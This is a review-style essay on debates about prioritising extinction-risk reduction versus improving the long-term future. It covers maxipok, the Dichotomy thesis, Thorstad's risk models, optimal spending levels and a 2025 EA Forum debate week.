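By the same arithmetic, an authoritarian world government would be worth having if it removed a risk greater than 5%, and many people think the risk from AI is greater than that. People with different moral views could also disagree about the case even if they all condemned both extinction and authoritarian rule. Someone who believes in a right to self-government might reject the world government even if it removed a 10% risk. Someone with a suffering-focused view would want to know how the government would treat animals and digital minds.

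### Are possible futures either excellent or worthless?

Maxipok would avoid this problem if such intermediate losses never arose. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a stricter version of this idea Dichotomy, which holds that almost every possible future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do could lead to anything in between. If so, we can make a large difference only by making the excellent futures more likely. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe Dichotomy.

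Perhaps civilisations that are good enough keep getting better. One that achieved 1% of the possible value might continue to learn until it achieved 90%. Economics suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on doing good. As she gets richer, extra comforts matter less and less to her, so f levels off, but g keeps rising in a straight line. Once she is rich enough, she will spend nearly all her extra money on doing good, even if she cares about it only a little.

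MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish desires don't level off, such as the desire to collect galaxies the way other people collect stamps. People who sincerely want to do good might also be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to their favourite god. An immortal dictator might learn the moral truth and ignore it, or deliberately avoid learning it.

Another defence of maxipok is that goodness has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. This defence fails if badness has no such limit.

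The remaining defence is that the best use of resources is vastly better than any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the best possible product "valorium". If valorium produces over a thousand times as much value as the alternatives, any future without it is nearly worthless by comparison.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

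Readers can also test their own preferences. Would you give up ten years as good as the best experiences of your life for three days of the best experience possible, followed by almost ten years that were neither good nor bad overall? Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so if you refuse, you seem to think the best possible experience is less than 1,200 times as good as the best you have known. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, partly because such intuitions might reflect a lack of imagination.

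Even if valorium exists, groups might divide up space, and only some might produce it. If the groups producing it controlled a tenth of the resources, the future would have about a tenth of the value possible. Raising their share by one percentage point would then be worth about ten times as much as lowering the risk of extinction by the same amount, because extinction would destroy only that tenth. One reader objected that with a huge number of groups the differences would average out, so the total would be hard to change and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most.

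Moral uncertainty weakens Dichotomy further. Suppose you give equal weight to a view on which every future is worth either 0 or 100 and a view on which futures are spread evenly between those values. Averaging the two spreads half of the probability across the whole range, so you have reason to care whether a future is worth 40 or 60.

This would be misleading if much more were at stake on the first view, but whether that is so depends on disputed methods of comparing theories. MacAskill and Assadi accept that some of these methods favour valorium, but think they prove too much. Suppose you have a 90% credence that the best use of resources is ten times as good as ordinary uses, a 9% credence that it is 1,000 times as good and a 1% credence that it is 100,000 times as good. These possibilities contribute 9, 90 and 1,000 to the expected value, so the least likely one accounts for most of it.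 If you consider still more extreme possibilities, the expected value may grow without limit.

### How could a small difference last?

A 5% loss outweighs a 1% risk of extinction only if the loss lasts about as long as civilisation does. MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways a loss could last that long, both involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly anything a human mind can. AGI might pursue fixed goals of its own, or it might permanently enforce a constitution that humans had written.

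Space settlement could also make an early division of power permanent. Star systems are so far apart that a group might be able to defend one against a much stronger attacker. The defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The groups that arrived first could then keep their territory, values, and forms of government.

Events that seem temporary could affect both processes. A dictator who seized power for ten years might use that time to find a way to stay for another twenty. By then, he might have AGI to make his rule permanent.

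MacAskill and Assadi therefore recommend work on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Examples include the legal rights of digital minds, the division of resources in space, and the control of AGI. Governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space, or make important treaties expire unless renewed.

It is hard to show that anyone can achieve these aims. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that people have been trying to change values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. They see no mechanism that would make an improvement as reliably permanent as extinction. One reader of MacAskill and Assadi suggested that an AGI enforcing a constitution would keep learning about the world, which might gradually change how it understood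 the constitution's terms.

Experts disagree about the probabilities too. In the symposium, MacAskill said that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

### Is maxipok only a rule of thumb?

Some readers think MacAskill and Assadi have refuted a stronger principle than the one Bostrom proposed. In MacAskill and Assadi's version, when the stakes for the distant future are highest, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. A single important exception would refute this, but a rule of thumb like Bostrom's can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. One reader argued that replacing it would require a rule that leads people to better decisions in practice.

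The same reader defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. Most things we could lock in that led away from the best outcomes might leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and under maxipok, we would already have reason to prevent them. A permanent world government that reduced the future's value by only 5% would be possible but unusual.

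This is a good reply if the best futures are far better than most others. That is the claim about valorium, and MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about it. The reply also makes preventing existential catastrophe a much broader aim, which could include deciding how to treat digital minds, design a world constitution and divide up space. Two people could agree to put prevention first and still disagree about which of these projects to fund and what would count as success.

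People with different values may find it easier to follow a simple rule together. Another reader thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. That could be a reason to negotiate treaties about survival even if an individual donor could do more good by supporting something else.

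A comment on *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, raises a more basic difficulty. We might reduce the danger from AI by slowing its development, or by solving alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. If we don't know which is better, neither maxipok nor a rule to improve the future can help us choose.

### Why a high risk can lower the value of prevention

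In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction can make it less valuable to reduce that risk, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway. His objection is compatible with both Dichotomy and the total view.

He starts with a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v, and each has the same probability of extinction, r. Nothing of value comes after extinction. We have a probability of (1 − r) of surviving one century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on, so the future is worth

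v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries. Our chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If we survive, we gain this century's value, v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The expected gain is therefore

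f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to save us, but the future it saves is proportionally shorter. Halving the risk is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it completely is worth only one century.

We can apply this model to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate by assuming that each century contains 10 billion lives and that $1 billion lowers this century's risk by 1 in 100,000. If the total risk is 20% a century, the spending saves 10⁻⁵ × 10¹⁰/0.2 = 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 lives per $100. That is twice as many as the nets save, compared with 4,000 times as many under the smallest estimate of the number of future lives.

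But someone who thinks the total risk is 20% probably thinks AI contributes more than the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill assumed. If AI accounts for half of the 20%, and $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk, f is 0.5%. The spending then saves 50 million lives, or 5 lives per $100, which is 200 times as many as the nets save. Thorstad's model doesn't imply that AI safety is a poor use of money, and he accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable. But the model does undermine the idea that the size of the future makes it easy to compare AI safety with other causes.

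The results change if later centuries are more valuable, for example because more people live in them.

| Value of later centuries | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

*Value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth, in units of the present century's value, in Thorstad's models.*

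Growth makes prevention more valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. Lasting reductions in risk also add less value than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it to 18% adds only five ninths of the value of one century.

### Could AI end the dangerous period?

People who think the risk is high usually reply that it won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they acquire dangerous technology and before they learn to control it. Suppose this period lasts N centuries with a risk of r in each, after which the risk falls to s. Most of the value of cutting this century's risk then comes from making it more likely that we reach the safe period. This part of the gain is

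f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

*High risk, low reward* contains the following results for a risk of 20% during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

*Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries, if the risk later falls.*

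Prevention is extremely valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe if she survives the weekend, so she should do all she can to survive it. The other will be safe only after a year and will almost certainly die before then whatever he does, so he should try to enjoy the time he has.

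Thorstad examines several reasons to expect risk to fall sharply and finds them inadequate. Colonies on other planets would protect us against asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably reach Mars too. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, which could eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, while the greatest dangers come from new technology.

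He sets aside the argument that AI might itself end the dangerous period, because it raises too many questions for a single paper. AI might do this, for example, by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. For people who worry mainly about AI, this may be the best reason to expect the risk to fall. If a well-aligned superintelligence could prevent wars, engineered diseases and attacks by other AIs, the dangerous period might be short and the later risk very low.

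In that case, though, the quality of the safe period also matters a great deal. Suppose there are two dangerous centuries and the later risk is 0.1% per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. Making the safe period 5% better is worth about 32, because we have a 64% chance of reaching it and it is worth 999 centuries. An authority that could keep the risk so low for so long might also make its own values permanent, as in the example of the world government. So the assumption that makes survival so valuable also makes it more important who is in control afterwards.

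### How much should we spend?

Even if the next dollar should go to preventing catastrophe, it doesn't follow that every dollar should. Greaves and Tarsney make this distinction for longtermism, the view that the most important feature of what we do now is its effect on the distant future. They say the usual argument for longtermism supports only a minimal version, on which philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct much more money and effort towards risks from technology.

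An expansive version would also apply to nearly all other decisions, and would remain true even if the world already spent more than half its income on the distant future. Greaves and Tarsney think this is much more speculative. A transport minister can't give the bus budget to AI researchers. A good breakfast might affect the distant future by making you slightly more productive and so slightly increasing economic growth, but it is very hard to say whether such a weak effect matters more than enjoying it.

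To estimate how much the world should spend, they assume that the good done by each extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. They put current spending on existential risk at about $1 billion a year, or 0.001% of world income. The alternative is to give the money to people who live on $500 a year. If everyone in the world lived on that amount, total consumption would be about 4% of world income.

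- Suppose a dollar spent on prevention now does ten times as much good as a dollar given to the very poor. Prevention would lose this advantage once spending on it rose tenfold, to 0.01% of world income. That is 1/400 of the 4%, so the best division gives prevention 1/400 as much as consumption, or about 0.25% of world income.
- Suppose it does 10,000 times as much good. Spending could then rise to 10% of world income before the advantage disappeared. That is two and a half times the 4%, so the best division gives prevention about 71% of world income and leaves about $3,571 a year for each person.

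According to Greaves and Tarsney, some longtermists believe the advantage is ten to one or less, and others believe it is 10,000 to one or more. The difference between Greaves and MacAskill's estimate and Thorstad's model has similar consequences. If we treat malaria nets and cash for the poor as equally good, an advantage of 4,000 to one means spending half of world income on prevention. An advantage of 200 to one means spending about 5%, and two to one means 0.05%.

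Greaves and Tarsney imagine a world that spends most of its income on prevention, where nearly everyone works on reducing risk, lives on rice and beans, and has little health care and no entertainment. They think people would rebel or burn out. Once the most direct safety work has enough money, the best way to reduce risk might be to improve education and government, which would also benefit people now. They add that even if a huge sacrifice would have the best results, we might have no duty to make it. Most people who don't feel obliged to give away 99% of their income still think they should give something.

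### Survival or a better future?

In March 2025, the EA Forum held a week-long debate about whether to prioritize survival or the quality of the future. The forum's post *Announcing* asked whether one more person or donor would do more good by making the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life less likely or by improving the futures in which such life survives. Members voted by placing their pictures on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement that reducing the risk of extinction was better, and many explained their votes.

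In a short post in *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill pointed out that, under the debate's definition, it wouldn't count as extinction if AIs killed every human but formed a lasting civilisation. Most work on AI safety therefore counted as improving the future rather than reducing extinction. William Kiely ignored this definition and voted fairly strongly for reducing extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted it and voted the other way, because he thought most of the existential risk from AI wouldn't end intelligent life. Because two people who both wanted to prevent an AI takeover could vote on opposite sides, the votes are a poor guide to how highly members ranked AI safety.

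Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, favoured reducing extinction risk partly because of moral uncertainty. People a century ago had ideas of a good future that would probably seem bad to him now, so he was reluctant to do more than make sure there would be a future. He thought most moral frameworks recommend reducing extinction risk, and he knew of no other way of shaping the future with such wide support. Michael St Jules disagreed because he saw no value in creating future people for their own sake, but cared about how well life would go for the enormous number who will exist if we survive. David Mathers said he had no idea, which DiGiovanni called the most honest answer.

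Wide support can also be a reason for an individual to work on something else. In the symposium, MacAskill calculated that avoiding a 0.1% chance of everyone in the US dying would be worth over $1 trillion to the country, based on the government's value of about $10 million per life. He doesn't expect the government to spend that much, but he expects it to do much more as the dangers become clearer. But hardly anyone is trying to make sure that people use distant galaxies well, or that an unaligned AI creates a somewhat better future, so one more person might achieve more by working on those problems.

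Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for small risks could measure how much a country would pay to avoid extinction. Neglect might also have a less encouraging explanation. The AI researcher Tyler John described attempts to steer the distant future, a little cynically, as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. If he is right, such projects may be neglected because people with other values have reason to oppose them.

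The forum member jackva thought the debate might alienate people who would support both sides and had little practical use, since few projects clearly belong to only one. A comment on the announcement compares an AI takeover to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it might kill you and because you might survive with a much worse life. A donor who wants to prevent a takeover can do so for either reason. But a donor choosing between defences against engineered pandemics and legal protection for digital minds has to decide how much a longer future is worth compared with a better one.
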